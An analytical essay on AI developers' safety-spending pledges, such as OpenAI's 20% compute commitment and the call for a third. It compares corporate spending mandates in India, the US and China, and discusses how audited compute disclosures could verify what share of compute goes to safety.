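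The details of the shortage come from about half a dozen people who knew the team's work and spoke to Kahn anonymously. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and instead got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

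The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned after a staff revolt. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Several also said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. If so, the public pledge did not do much for the team, because a team with a firm claim to a fifth of the company's 2023 compute shouldn't have needed an influential member to get it.

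The team was very likely short of computing power. Several of the anonymous sources agreed on this, Leike publicly described a shortage, and OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment. The sources had an ordinary reason to stay anonymous, as they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. However, they may have understood their own team's needs better than those of other teams.

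It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its pledge. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team whether it would get 20% a year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI meant the last of these, it could repeatedly refuse the team's requests in the early years and still be on schedule.

OpenAI presented the end of the team as a reorganisation. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had folded the researchers into its wider research division. This has some merit, since safety researchers who work beside the people building a model have more chance to influence it. But it also made the pledge harder to check. A separate team has a compute budget that somebody can compare with a promise, but when the same group works on safety and capabilities, somebody has to decide how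 much of its compute was for safety.

### OpenAI's reply to the Senate

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the real percentage was.

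The senators had described a different pledge from the one OpenAI made. The company had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it had later, and had promised it for superintelligence alignment rather than AI safety in general.

OpenAI replied at the end of the month that it was upholding its commitment. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported this as a promise to allocate 20% of the company's computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI's own phrase, "the computing resources we had secured", was closer to the original pledge. But OpenAI described the purpose as AI safety, and said the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team.

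OpenAI was right about the team, because the 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute. Its claim about the purpose was much weaker, because aligning superintelligence is one part of AI safety and the company had listed its work on current models separately in 2023. The 2024 wording would let OpenAI count both the testing of ChatGPT and the monitoring it expanded in 2026 towards the 20%. In its reply, OpenAI also changed "four years" to a "multi-year period" and gave no figure for the compute that safety work had received so far.

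The new wording makes relabelling possible, since existing work could count towards the target once OpenAI had widened the definition.

In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a figure for the team's share (Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered it the same day). The newsletter Tech Brew summarises their finding as about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not say who supplied the number, or whether it is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured in 2023 or of what it was using at the time. The figure is consistent with what Kahn's sources said two years earlier, but some of the same people may have supplied it, so it may not be independent confirmation.

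It is also consistent with the slowest schedule Kahn's source described, which began with 1% or 2% a year. The four years end in July 2027, when a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 will probably be a tiny part of what it uses, and under the 2024 definition the company could keep the literal promise easily. The team OpenAI announced alongside the pledge no longer existed by May 2024, and Leike had left.

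### The call for a third

Three months after OpenAI set its own share at 20 per cent, Bengio and 24 colleagues released a paper calling on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The group included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They released the paper a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, and the journal *Science* published it in May 2024.

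Their share is a share of ongoing spending, so it would grow with the budget. It is also set in money, which can pay for researchers as well as chips, and is calculated without counting the cost of serving customers.

The numerator is broad. It includes research on how to oversee AI systems that are good at producing false but convincing answers, understand what happens inside models, and make models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations. It also includes tests for dangerous abilities, defences against AI-enabled attacks, and work to reduce bias and take account of the values of different populations. A company could therefore meet the target by spending its entire third on making its products more reliable and less biased, without studying how to control a system smarter than its makers.

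The main reason for such a large share was that safety research had been neglected. Bengio and colleagues cited estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. If budgets were split in the same way, reaching a third would mean multiplying safety's share by between 11 and 33. Publications are a rough guide to budgets, though, especially at companies that keep much of their research private.

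They also argued that safety would not improve automatically as models became more capable. A developer can increase capability by training a bigger model with more compute, but they thought that problems such as honesty and oversight needed dedicated research, and perhaps breakthroughs. This research takes time, and they judged that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. Bengio made the same point to reporters, according to Insurance Journal, saying that AI was "progressing much faster than the precautions taken".

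Insurance Journal also reported that some companies complained about compliance costs and disproportionate legal liability. These are objections to regulation in general and have little to do with whether a third is the right amount. The researchers had asked for a good deal of regulation, including legal liability for foreseeable harms. Until it arrived, they wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments, which set out the safety measures a company will take if its models show particular dangerous abilities. So they wanted outcome commitments alongside a spending target, which they did not expect to work alone.

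### Whether the number is arbitrary

Bengio and colleagues do not derive the figure of one third. They describe it as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, but if capabilities got the other two thirds of the budget, safety would get only half as much. The two would be equal only if another third went to neither. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement why it had chosen 20% either.

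A critic can reasonably say that no fixed share could be right. How much a company should spend on safety depends on what the next dollar or GPU-hour would achieve, which differs between companies and changes over time. A company with plenty of chips and no good ideas might waste most of a one-third share. A company that is close to solving an important problem and about to train a much more dangerous model might need to spend far more than a third for a few months.

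The objection is particularly strong for shares of compute. Leike told 80,000 Hours that if all his team needed was to go around asking for more chips, "we've mostly won". He expected compute to matter a lot eventually but thought there was a real research problem to solve first. A company at that stage might make more progress by hiring ten good researchers than by doubling its current researchers' compute.

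Still, many useful rules contain arbitrary numbers. Nobody can show that a speed limit of 30 miles per hour is better than one of 29 or 31, but drivers and police need to agree on one. A stated percentage likewise gives outsiders something to hold a company to. The senators could ask OpenAI about its 20% because the company had named a number. A question about a "substantial investment" in safety would have been much easier to evade.

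Precision also matters less when a company is a long way from any plausible target. If it spends 2% on safety and the right amount is somewhere between 15% and 40%, it should spend more now and can decide later whether to aim for 20% or 33%. This defence gets weaker as spending approaches the target, when a company might fund poor projects to fill the quota or treat the minimum as a maximum.

Speed limits are only a partial comparison, because crashes are common enough to show that a limit is wrong, while AI disasters are too rare to provide the same kind of evidence.

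## How companies outside AI have met spending requirements

Several governments have set spending thresholds for companies, and economists have measured how the companies responded. India asked large companies to spend 2% of their profits on social causes. The United States required health insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care and improving its quality. China gave a large tax cut to companies whose research spending passed a certain share of their sales.

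Spending rose in all three countries. But some of India's most generous companies cut back towards the minimum, American insurers paid out more without lasting cuts in premiums, and Chinese companies moved other costs into their research accounts.

### A floor that became a target in India

India's Companies Act of 2013 set a spending rule for any company that made a net profit of more than 50 million rupees (about $770,000) in a year, or that passed much higher thresholds for sales or net worth. As first enacted, the rule set a minimum of 2% of the company's average profit over the previous three years. The money had to go to corporate social responsibility (CSR), which the government defined broadly to include schools, health, the environment and the arts. Normal business spending did not count, nor did anything meant to benefit the company's own employees or a political party.

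A company could spend less than 2% if it explained why. If it neither spent the 2% nor explained, it faced a fine of 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each further day, according to *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016). A full year of noncompliance would therefore cost the company less than $6,000, and each officer at fault would owe the same. Every company above the threshold also had to set up a board committee on CSR, publish a policy and follow it, even if it had a reason for spending less than 2%.

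The rule took effect in the financial year that ended in March 2015. Dharmapala and Khanna compared companies above and below the thresholds, before and after that date. They found that the law made a company about 33 percentage points more likely to spend anything on CSR and raised spending by about 6 million rupees per company. Most companies didn't have to disclose CSR before the law, so the researchers treated missing figures as zero. Some of the apparent increase may therefore come from companies reporting what they already did. But spending also rose among the companies that had published figures.

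The data are better for the largest companies, because the securities regulator had already told the top 100 to disclose their CSR spending. Fifty-five of them had complete figures and made a profit in both years.

| Where the company started | Share of profit, 2014 | Share of profit, 2015 | Total spending, 2014 | Total spending, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% (45 companies) | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
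| 2% or more (10 companies) | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

Together the 55 companies spent about 16% more than the year before. But cuts by the ten generous companies offset about 40% of the increase from the other 45.

The ten companies might have cut back anyway, since an unusually generous year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this by looking at companies that started between 1% and 2% of profit. The typical company spent about 1% in 2014, so if spending was simply returning to normal, these companies should have cut theirs too. Instead they raised it by about 0.4 percentage points. In 2015 a large group of companies also spent 2%, having moved there from above and below. No such group had existed the year before.

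The required minimum seems to have become a target for these companies. But the evidence that it led generous companies to spend less comes from only ten of them, and because the law covered every large company, there was no similar group to compare them with.

A legal requirement to give could lead a company to give less if it had been giving to stand out, which Dharmapala and Khanna suggest was true of some companies. If most companies give nothing, one that gives 4% looks unusually public-spirited. Once the others give 2%, it might have to give 8% to look as good, and it may decide that this isn't worth the money. Another possibility is that companies took the number in the law as the proper amount.

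A later study, *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023), similarly found that companies that had voluntarily engaged in CSR cut their CSR spending after the law and advertised more, probably to make up for the lost publicity. According to Columbia Business School (2022), where Rajgopal works, one senior executive said that boards no longer discussed what the company did and instead asked "does it count as CSR".

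Columbia Business School reported that an earlier version of that study estimated the fall at 67%. This is hard to reconcile with Dharmapala and Khanna's figures, because many of the 45 companies that increased their spending must also have been giving voluntarily. The most committed givers cut back in each study, but the findings differ on how widespread the effect was.

Many companies chose to explain a shortfall rather than spend the full 2%. Of 53 large companies whose reports Dharmapala and Khanna could use, about a third spent 2% or more, and nearly all the others gave a reason for falling short. The reasons were often weak. Some companies said the rule was new or that they had struggled to find worthy causes in time, and several promised to make up the difference later. Two years after the law took effect, 37 of India's 100 largest companies were still spending less than 2%.

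Investors expected the rule to cost companies money. When the plan was first reported in August 2010, as a strict requirement with no option to explain noncompliance instead, shares in companies just above the profit threshold fell by about 3% relative to those just below it. The statistical evidence for this is borderline, but Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017) also found a fall, averaging 4.1%, in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*

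### Higher medical bills in the United States

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires American health insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on medical claims and on improving the quality of care. Since 2011 the minimum has been 80% for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85% for large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. For example, an insurer subject to the 80% minimum that collects $100 in premiums and spends $79 of it on claims and quality improvement owes a refund of $1.

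Twenty-nine states already had rules like this, but many were lax. *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) reports that half of these states set a minimum of 65% or less. State officials also tended to judge insurers on forecast costs without checking what they later spent. Even in states with a minimum of 75% or more, over 40% of individual coverage in 2010 was in plans that missed it. The federal rule relied on actual spending, and insurers refunded more than $1 billion for 2011 alone.

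The government wanted premiums to fall, but an insurer below the minimum can also comply by paying more in claims, and may prefer to. Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and pays $75 in claims, leaving $25 for administration and profit. To reach 80% by cutting premiums, it would have to charge $93.75 and would keep $18.75. If it let claims rise to $80 instead, it would keep $20. It would also keep $20 if it held claims at $75 and refunded $5, but it would have to continue bargaining with hospitals for savings that all went to its customers.

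To test how insurers responded to the rule, Cicala and colleagues used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had averaged below the minimum in the five years before the rule with insurers that already complied. In the individual market, the insurers below the minimum had been about 8 percentage points short on average, and the rule raised their ratio by 7.3 points.

Nearly all of this came from higher claims. Claims per customer at these insurers rose about 7% more than expected from their past trend and the other insurers' experience, and the gap passed 11% by 2013. Premiums may have dipped in the first year, but there was no lasting fall. The rise in claims on employers' policies was about 2%, but this estimate is imprecise, partly because the data did not separate small employers from large ones. Other parts of the health reform started around the same time and could account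 for some of the difference, although claims departed sharply from their trend in 2011.

Insurers also tried to relabel costs, lobbying for the right to count expenses such as nurses' telephone hotlines as quality improvement, according to the American Economic Association's summary *Capping health insurers' profit margins* (2019). But Cicala and colleagues found that administrative spending changed far too little to explain the rise in claims, so most of the extra medical spending was real rather than relabelled.

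How patients benefited from the extra spending is much less clear. Insurers could have paid hospitals higher prices for the same treatment, or covered more treatment and left patients with smaller bills. Marone told the AEA that some of the money had "in all likelihood" reduced what patients paid. The researchers did not estimate how the extra spending was divided between these uses, and drew no conclusion about whether the public was better off.

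Officials treated the higher ratios as a success. They estimated customers' savings by calculating what premiums the insurers would have charged for their current claims at the old ratios. This method overstates savings if the rule caused claims to rise. If an insurer's claims rose from $75 to $80 and it kept charging $100, its customers would pay the same as before. Officials would still count $6.67 in savings, because $80 is 75% of $106.67.

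### Real and relabelled research in China

China's InnoCom programme taxes qualifying companies' profits at 15%, instead of the standard rate, which has been 25% since 2008. To qualify, a company must spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development, which after 2008 was 3% for large companies, 4% for medium ones and 6% for small ones. It must also employ enough graduates, sell enough high-tech products and pass a special audit.

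A company just short of the threshold can gain a lot by crossing it. Suppose a large company has sales of 300 million yuan and profits of 30 million, and spends 2.9% of its sales on research. Another 300,000 yuan would take it to 3% and save it about 3 million yuan in tax.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies' R&D spending clustered at the minimum required for a tax cut, which was 3% of sales for large companies, 4% for medium ones and 6% for small ones. No group clustered at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned companies did not cluster at 3% until 2008, when they lost a separate tax break and had more reason to qualify for this one. These patterns leave little doubt that the tax cut caused the clustering.

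Chen and colleagues estimate that, among companies close enough to the threshold to respond, the programme raised reported research spending in 2011 by about 25% for large companies, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones. These averages include many companies that did not respond. About half of the large companies that could have raised their spending to the threshold stayed below it, perhaps because they could not meet the other conditions.

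Signs of relabelling also appeared elsewhere in the accounts. Chinese companies report research as one kind of administrative expense, alongside items such as office equipment and business travel. At the threshold, the other administrative expenses dropped suddenly. For large companies, the drop equalled 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Some of the drop could reflect honest changes, such as more careful accounting of research that a company was already doing, but renaming office costs as research would produce the same drop.

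Chen and colleagues modelled how large companies choose between doing research and relabelling other spending as research, in order to separate the two. They estimate that relabelling made up 24.2% of the research that participating companies reported. The share was about 4% at companies that relabelled little and 42% at those that relabelled heavily. Real research also rose, by 16.4% at the median company and by 10% to 29% at most others.

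Relabelling accounted for 24.2% of all the research these companies reported, and for a larger share of the increase. Suppose a company reports 100 units of research, of which 24 are relabelled and 76 are real. If the tax cut raised its real research by 16.4%, it would have done about 65 units without the cut. The reported increase is then 35 units, of which 24 are relabelled and 11 are real. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that more than half of a typical participant's reported increase was relabelling.

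The real part was still worth having. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a company's real research would raise its productivity by 9%.

They also found that companies mostly cheated where it was easy. A company could move a manager's salary from one heading to another without involving a trading partner's invoice that tax officials could check. Inventing purchases or hiding sales was harder because officials held those invoices, and the researchers found no sign that companies had manipulated their sales figures to qualify.

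More generous tax cuts increased relabelling. In simulations with a 6% threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% added almost 10 percentage points to the relabelled share. The larger tax cut attracted companies that had fewer good research projects and so more reason to fake them.

The audits probably helped. Because companies had to apply, officials could concentrate on a limited number of them, whereas a tax credit open to everyone would leave the same inspectors with more companies to check. In the model, an ordinary tax credit buys real research at a much lower cost if companies report honestly, but the threshold programme is cheaper if about a quarter of the research spending they report is relabelled spending on other things.

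### What carries over to AI

All three governments defined what spending counted, relied on accounts that somebody could check, and set financial consequences through fines, refunds or taxes. Voluntary AI pledges have had little of this, so an unenforced pledge will probably raise spending by less than these rules did.

India offers the closest comparison. In 2009 its government published voluntary guidelines that urged companies to take up corporate social responsibility (CSR), but Dharmapala and Khanna report that the guidelines had little apparent effect. A later law on CSR spending worked much better, even though the fine was tiny and companies that didn't spend the money could explain why instead. This suggests that an AI spending rule might not need heavy penalties if developers had to publish their figures and make a board committee responsible for them. But the Indian companies also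 knew that the government had nearly made the spending compulsory and could do so later.

Participating Chinese companies relabelled about a quarter of their research despite a legal definition and special audits. An AI developer that writes its own definition of safety research has far more room to relabel, especially since much research serves both safety and capabilities. It can also widen the definition later, as OpenAI did with its 20% pledge.

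But a developer that faces no fine and stands to gain no tax cut has less reason to relabel other spending as safety spending, since it can simply fall short of its pledge. Relabelling will probably become a bigger problem for AI if governments start to reward or require safety spending.

India's exclusion of normal business spending would be worth copying in AI pledges, which could leave out any safety work that a developer needs to sell its products, such as filters that business customers demand. Outside evidence of spending would be harder to get. Chinese officials could compare a company's purchases with its suppliers' invoices, and an Indian charity could complain if a company falsely claimed to have given it money. A developer that runs safety experiments on its own chips has no supplier whose invoices outsiders could check, although its safety researchers can sometimes report a shortfall,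 as OpenAI's did when they told a reporter that they had not received the compute they were promised.

The American case shows that a company can spend the required money without serving the requirement's purpose. A developer could meet a pledge set in money by charging its safety team a high internal price for chips, much as an insurer could meet its minimum by paying hospitals more for the same operation. The safety budget would rise, but the researchers would run no extra experiments. Setting the pledge in units of compute would prevent this, though the team could still waste the compute.

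A minimum could also do more harm in AI than it did in India, because there are so few frontier developers. In India, 45 of the 55 large companies started below the minimum, so their increases outweighed the others' cuts. If one of four equally sized AI developers spent 30% of its research compute on safety and the other three spent 5% each, a minimum that brought all four to exactly 10% would lower the industry's average from 11.25% to 10%. The only cut would come from the developer with the most experience of safety research.

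One way to avoid this is to measure each company against its own past spending. The American tax credit for research, as Chen and colleagues describe it, pays only for spending above a base that usually depends on the company's spending in earlier years. A safety rule could likewise combine a minimum share for all developers with a requirement that no developer fall below its own recent share. That would protect the work of a developer already at 30%, but a developer that expected such a rule would have a reason to keep its share low until the rule arrived.

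## Checking where the compute and the money went

A minimum safety share only works if somebody can find out how much a developer really spent on safety. One way to check compute use is through the audited public accounts that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026, which they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

Dean and Larsen mainly want to slow AI progress by moving compute out of capabilities research, so they designed the disclosures to measure that research. The same records could also show how much compute went to safety, once someone decides what counts as safety work.

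### From job logs to a published share

The developer starts by logging every job that runs on its chips and how many chip-hours each job uses. For a research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. It also links the job to any AI agent that launched it and to any further jobs that the job launched, which helps at a company where agents launch many of the experiments. For customers' use of a model, the log records whether the results feed into training. Some customers have agreements that bar the developer from keeping their data, so for them the log would record the amount of text but not the text itself.

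The developer then converts hours on different chips into one unit, and the conversion rate can change the result a lot. Suppose safety jobs use 10,000 hours on H100 chips and capabilities jobs use 30,000 hours on a newer chip. Safety's share of the compute is 25% if every hour counts equally, 14% if one newer chip does the work of two H100s, and 10% if it does the work of three. A newer chip may be twice as fast at one task and three times as fast at another, so no single rate is exactly right. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their rates, which would let outsiders redo the calculation.

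Next, AI systems and people sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The developer also estimates how much compute sat idle because machines were down, waiting as spares or too new to have started work. The full breakdown for Dean and Larsen's invented company looks like this:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% |
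| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Including the customer use that feeds into training raises the capabilities share to 66%. The idle chips outnumber those used for all non-capabilities research, so an auditor would want evidence that they really were idle.

The developer would publish a breakdown like this perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 5% of the supposedly non-capabilities compute went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would have about a 79% chance of including at least one such project (1 − 0.95³⁰). A second report with a fresh sample would raise that to about 95%. Somebody would still have to recognise from the developer's description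 that the project was capabilities work.

Finally, the auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides this into two tasks. The auditor must confirm that the compute it can see went where the company claims, and that the company isn't using compute the auditor can't see.

Dean and Larsen think a duty to publish would also prompt a lot of checking inside the company, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't lying. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

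### Anthropic's week in July

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had taken about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic put AI-driven research at about 12%. The two figures may overlap, since AI can also do safety research.

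The 6% is a share of research compute, which normally excludes the chips that serve customers. Dean and Larsen's invented company has almost the same share if all its other research is safety work. If Anthropic divided its compute as that company does, safety work got about 4% of its total compute.

Anthropic reached the figure by adding up its compute use for the week. To compare it with another company's share, a reader would also need to know what each company counted as safety. In the same disclosure, Anthropic separately measured how much of its research AI carries out. It took about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents and had its model Claude judge how far AI had automated them. A developer could have a model sort its compute jobs in a similar way, though an auditor would have to check the model's judgements.

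Compute use in a single week can be very unusual. Suppose a safety team uses 6 units of compute every week, while capabilities research uses 94 units during a big training run and 44 units between runs. Safety's share is 6% during the run and 12% between runs, although the safety team's work hasn't changed. A developer that picks the week after seeing the numbers can pick a flattering one. One week also can't show whether the share is rising or falling, which matters because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down together. Reports every two weeks would solve most of these problems.

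Anthropic also cautioned that the share doesn't directly measure effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). This is a fair point, but a company could use it to excuse any share, however low, unless it also published another measure of effort, such as the number of people working on safety.

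Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor figures like these, but the evaluators may not be able to publish much of what they see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. A log of research jobs would be at least as sensitive, since it would list the company's experiments. The public would probably see a few percentages and have to trust the auditor about the rest.

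### Deciding what is safety work

Sorting the jobs is the hardest step. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that experts would apply in much the same way and that companies couldn't escape by redescribing their projects. They also want it to cover work that, if cut, would slow AI progress substantially.

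The simplest definition that passes these tests counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want a company under a limit to be able to use its remaining compute for safety research and for giving the public access to its models. They accept that any narrower definition will misclassify some work, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI development. They also think it hardly matters how a job is classified if it uses very little compute.

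A definition like this suits a limit on capabilities research, but a safety pledge also needs to distinguish safety work from other non-capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield count "narrow product development" as non-capabilities work, for instance, so a developer that reported all its non-capabilities research as safety could meet its pledge partly by improving its apps.

Training a model to follow instructions serves both safety and commercial purposes. A model that obeys its developer is easier to correct, and one that understands its users is less likely to delete their files by mistake. The training also makes the model a better product, so Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities work. A developer doing its own accounting would have more choice. Suppose it trains a model on a million examples, 50,000 of which teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer could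 claim all the compute for safety, or 5% of it, or only the extra compute that the refusals required. An auditor could confirm the number of examples and still not know which claim to accept.

Filters against misuse are more clearly safety work, but like OpenAI's monitoring, they are mostly a running cost. Dean and Larsen count filters separately in their breakdown of an invented company's compute. When the company moves compute away from capabilities research, the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for filters rises from 4% to 11%, so filters use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers in both cases. If a pledge counted filters as safety work, the increase in filtering alone would add 7 percentage points to the company's safety share.

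Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. It might reveal hidden aims in a model, but it might also help engineers understand why a model makes mistakes and how to train a better one. A project that improves capabilities slightly fits both of Dean and Larsen's categories. They define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", but non-capabilities research as having "minimal capabilities externalities", which allows for small side effects.

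A developer can use the same set of hacking problems to test a model for dangerous abilities and later to train one. The test was safety work when it ran, but if the results then go into training, the auditor may have to reclassify it after the company has published the report that included it.

The table below shows how much these decisions matter for a hypothetical developer that uses 1,000 units of research compute. Each row adds one more type of work to the developer's definition of safety.

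| Work added to the definition | Units | Total counted as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling future systems, including interpretability | 30 | 30 | 3% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 30 | 60 | 6% |
| Developing misuse filters | 20 | 80 | 8% |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests | 120 | 200 | 20% |

The developer can report anything from 3% to 20% of its compute as safety work without changing any computing job or lying about it. Instruction training accounts for most of that range, because it uses a lot of compute and can plausibly be counted as safety work.

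Research that serves both safety and capabilities also complicates the economic case for a fixed safety share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a developer that commits to a constant share before it knows how well safety research works. In the model, the developer loses little by committing early unless its safety work also advances capabilities, which could be true of a good deal of real research.

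Under a strict definition, research that improves a product gets no credit, so a developer trying to fill a quota will prefer safety research with no commercial use. But companies are most likely to adopt safety methods that also make their products better. Reporting mixed work separately would be more sensible. The developer in the table would then report 8% for safety and 12% for mixed work, and a pledge could say whether it covered one or both.

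### Whether an audit could confirm 6% or 33%

Even with an agreed definition, an audit can fail because a company miscategorizes capabilities work or uses compute that doesn't appear in its records. Dean and Larsen warn that both can happen without explicit deception, as employees adjust to whatever the company measures. They recommend that companies state in their disclosures that they do neither.

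They don't think the basic version of their method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with further measures, an audit could "limit error to ~6%" even then.

That summary doesn't give a base for the 6%. It most likely means 6% of the company's total compute, because the disclosure divides up that total and a company could secretly move compute from it into capabilities research. In Dean and Larsen's example, 68 of every 100 units of compute go to research, and an error of this size would be 6 units. The table shows what the true safety share of research compute could be if the whole error favoured the developer.

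| Reported safety share | True share if 6 units of "safety" were really capabilities work | True share if the company ran 6 more units of capabilities research off the books |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (about 4 units) | 0% | 5.5% |
| 33% (about 22 units) | 24% | 30% |

With an error of about 9 percentage points, an audit could not confirm that a developer reporting 6% had done any safety research, because the amount that might be misclassified is larger than the whole safety programme. It could confirm that a developer reporting 33% had done a lot, but not that it had kept a promise of a third. To prove that its true share was at least 6%, a developer would have to report about 15%, and to prove at least 33%, about 42%.

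If the error is measured against research compute, the result is similar. The true share would be between 0% and 12% for a reported 6%, and between 27% and 39% for a reported 33%. The audit would be far more useful if Dean and Larsen meant 6% of the reported figure. The true share would then be between 5.6% and 6.4% for a reported 6%, and between 31% and 35% for a reported 33%. That seems too precise for a method that depends on judging what thousands of jobs were for.

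Averaging many reports wouldn't necessarily help, since a company could misclassify the same projects every time. But Dean and Larsen's figure describes a company under pressure to hide capabilities work, and a safety pledge is easier to audit. An auditor verifying their proposed cap of 15% on capabilities compute has to check everything the company runs, while one verifying a minimum for safety can concentrate on the jobs that the company claims as safety work, which in the example use only 4% of its compute. The company also has every reason to identify and explain those jobs. An auditor who examined the largest of them closely could probably get the error well below 6 units.

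Unreported compute matters much less to a safety share, as the table shows, because it only makes the total larger. The auditor still needs some evidence of the total that doesn't come from the company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes outside estimates of the compute that five frontier developers use, which differs from what they own because some of them mostly rent. If a developer rents its chips, the auditor can compare the job log with the cloud company's invoices, much as Chinese tax officials could check purchases. The invoices would show how much compute the developer rented but not what it used the chips for. The auditors' workload would also be manageable because few companies have enough compute, which the United Nations counts as an advantage for verification.

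Governments that distrust one another would need stronger evidence than logs and invoices, such as hardware that records what a chip does. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical tools for this were not ready to deploy in December 2026. A developer that has volunteered a safety pledge and opened its records to an auditor doesn't need to wait for these tools.

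### Money and staff as alternatives

People have been auditing money for much longer than compute. An accountant can check a company's total spending against bank statements, invoices and payroll, and company directors already face penalties for false accounts. But a bill for chips doesn't show how they were used. If a developer runs safety experiments on a machine in the morning and trains a product on it in the afternoon, the accountant needs the job log to divide the cost. The company also has to spread the machine's price over the years it expects to use it, so the safety budget depends on that estimate.

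The rules for this sort of accounting are still unsettled. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) reports that nobody had resolved which activities to count or how to report them, and that the only public guidelines came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. One of the paper's principles is to count everything a project spends. Measuring the share spent on safety requires a rule like that, because a developer that left failed capabilities experiments out of its total would appear to spend a larger share on safety.

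Staff numbers are the easiest of the three to understand. Payroll records show how many people work for a company, and former employees can say whether the safety team was as large as the company claimed. A staffing quota is also harder to fill quickly than a compute quota, which one enormous experiment can fill. But many researchers divide their time between safety and other work, and few track their time in as much detail as a job log tracks compute. A company could also change people's job titles without changing what they do.

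The shares of staff, compute and money that go to safety can be quite different. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each per year, and 100 of them work on safety. It also spends $10 billion a year on research compute, 6% of it on safety. Safety then gets 10% of the staff, 6% of the compute, and 6.4% of the money ($700 million out of $11 billion). When a developer spends this much more on compute than on staff, a pledge of money is nearly the same as a pledge of compute. This developer could double its safety staff and raise its safety budget by only about 14%.

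Staff numbers are also becoming a poorer guide to how much research a company does. By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. If AI agents do most of the research, a safety team of 100 people with few chips may achieve much less than a team of 20 with plenty. A developer could guard against this by pledging a share of both staff and compute, since relabeling jobs or training runs as safety work would help it meet only one of the two pledges.

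## How capability thresholds, required safeguards and conditional pauses work

Job logs and payrolls can help an auditor check a spending pledge, but they are much less useful for checking an outcome commitment, which depends on what a developer's models can do and how well the developer has protected them.

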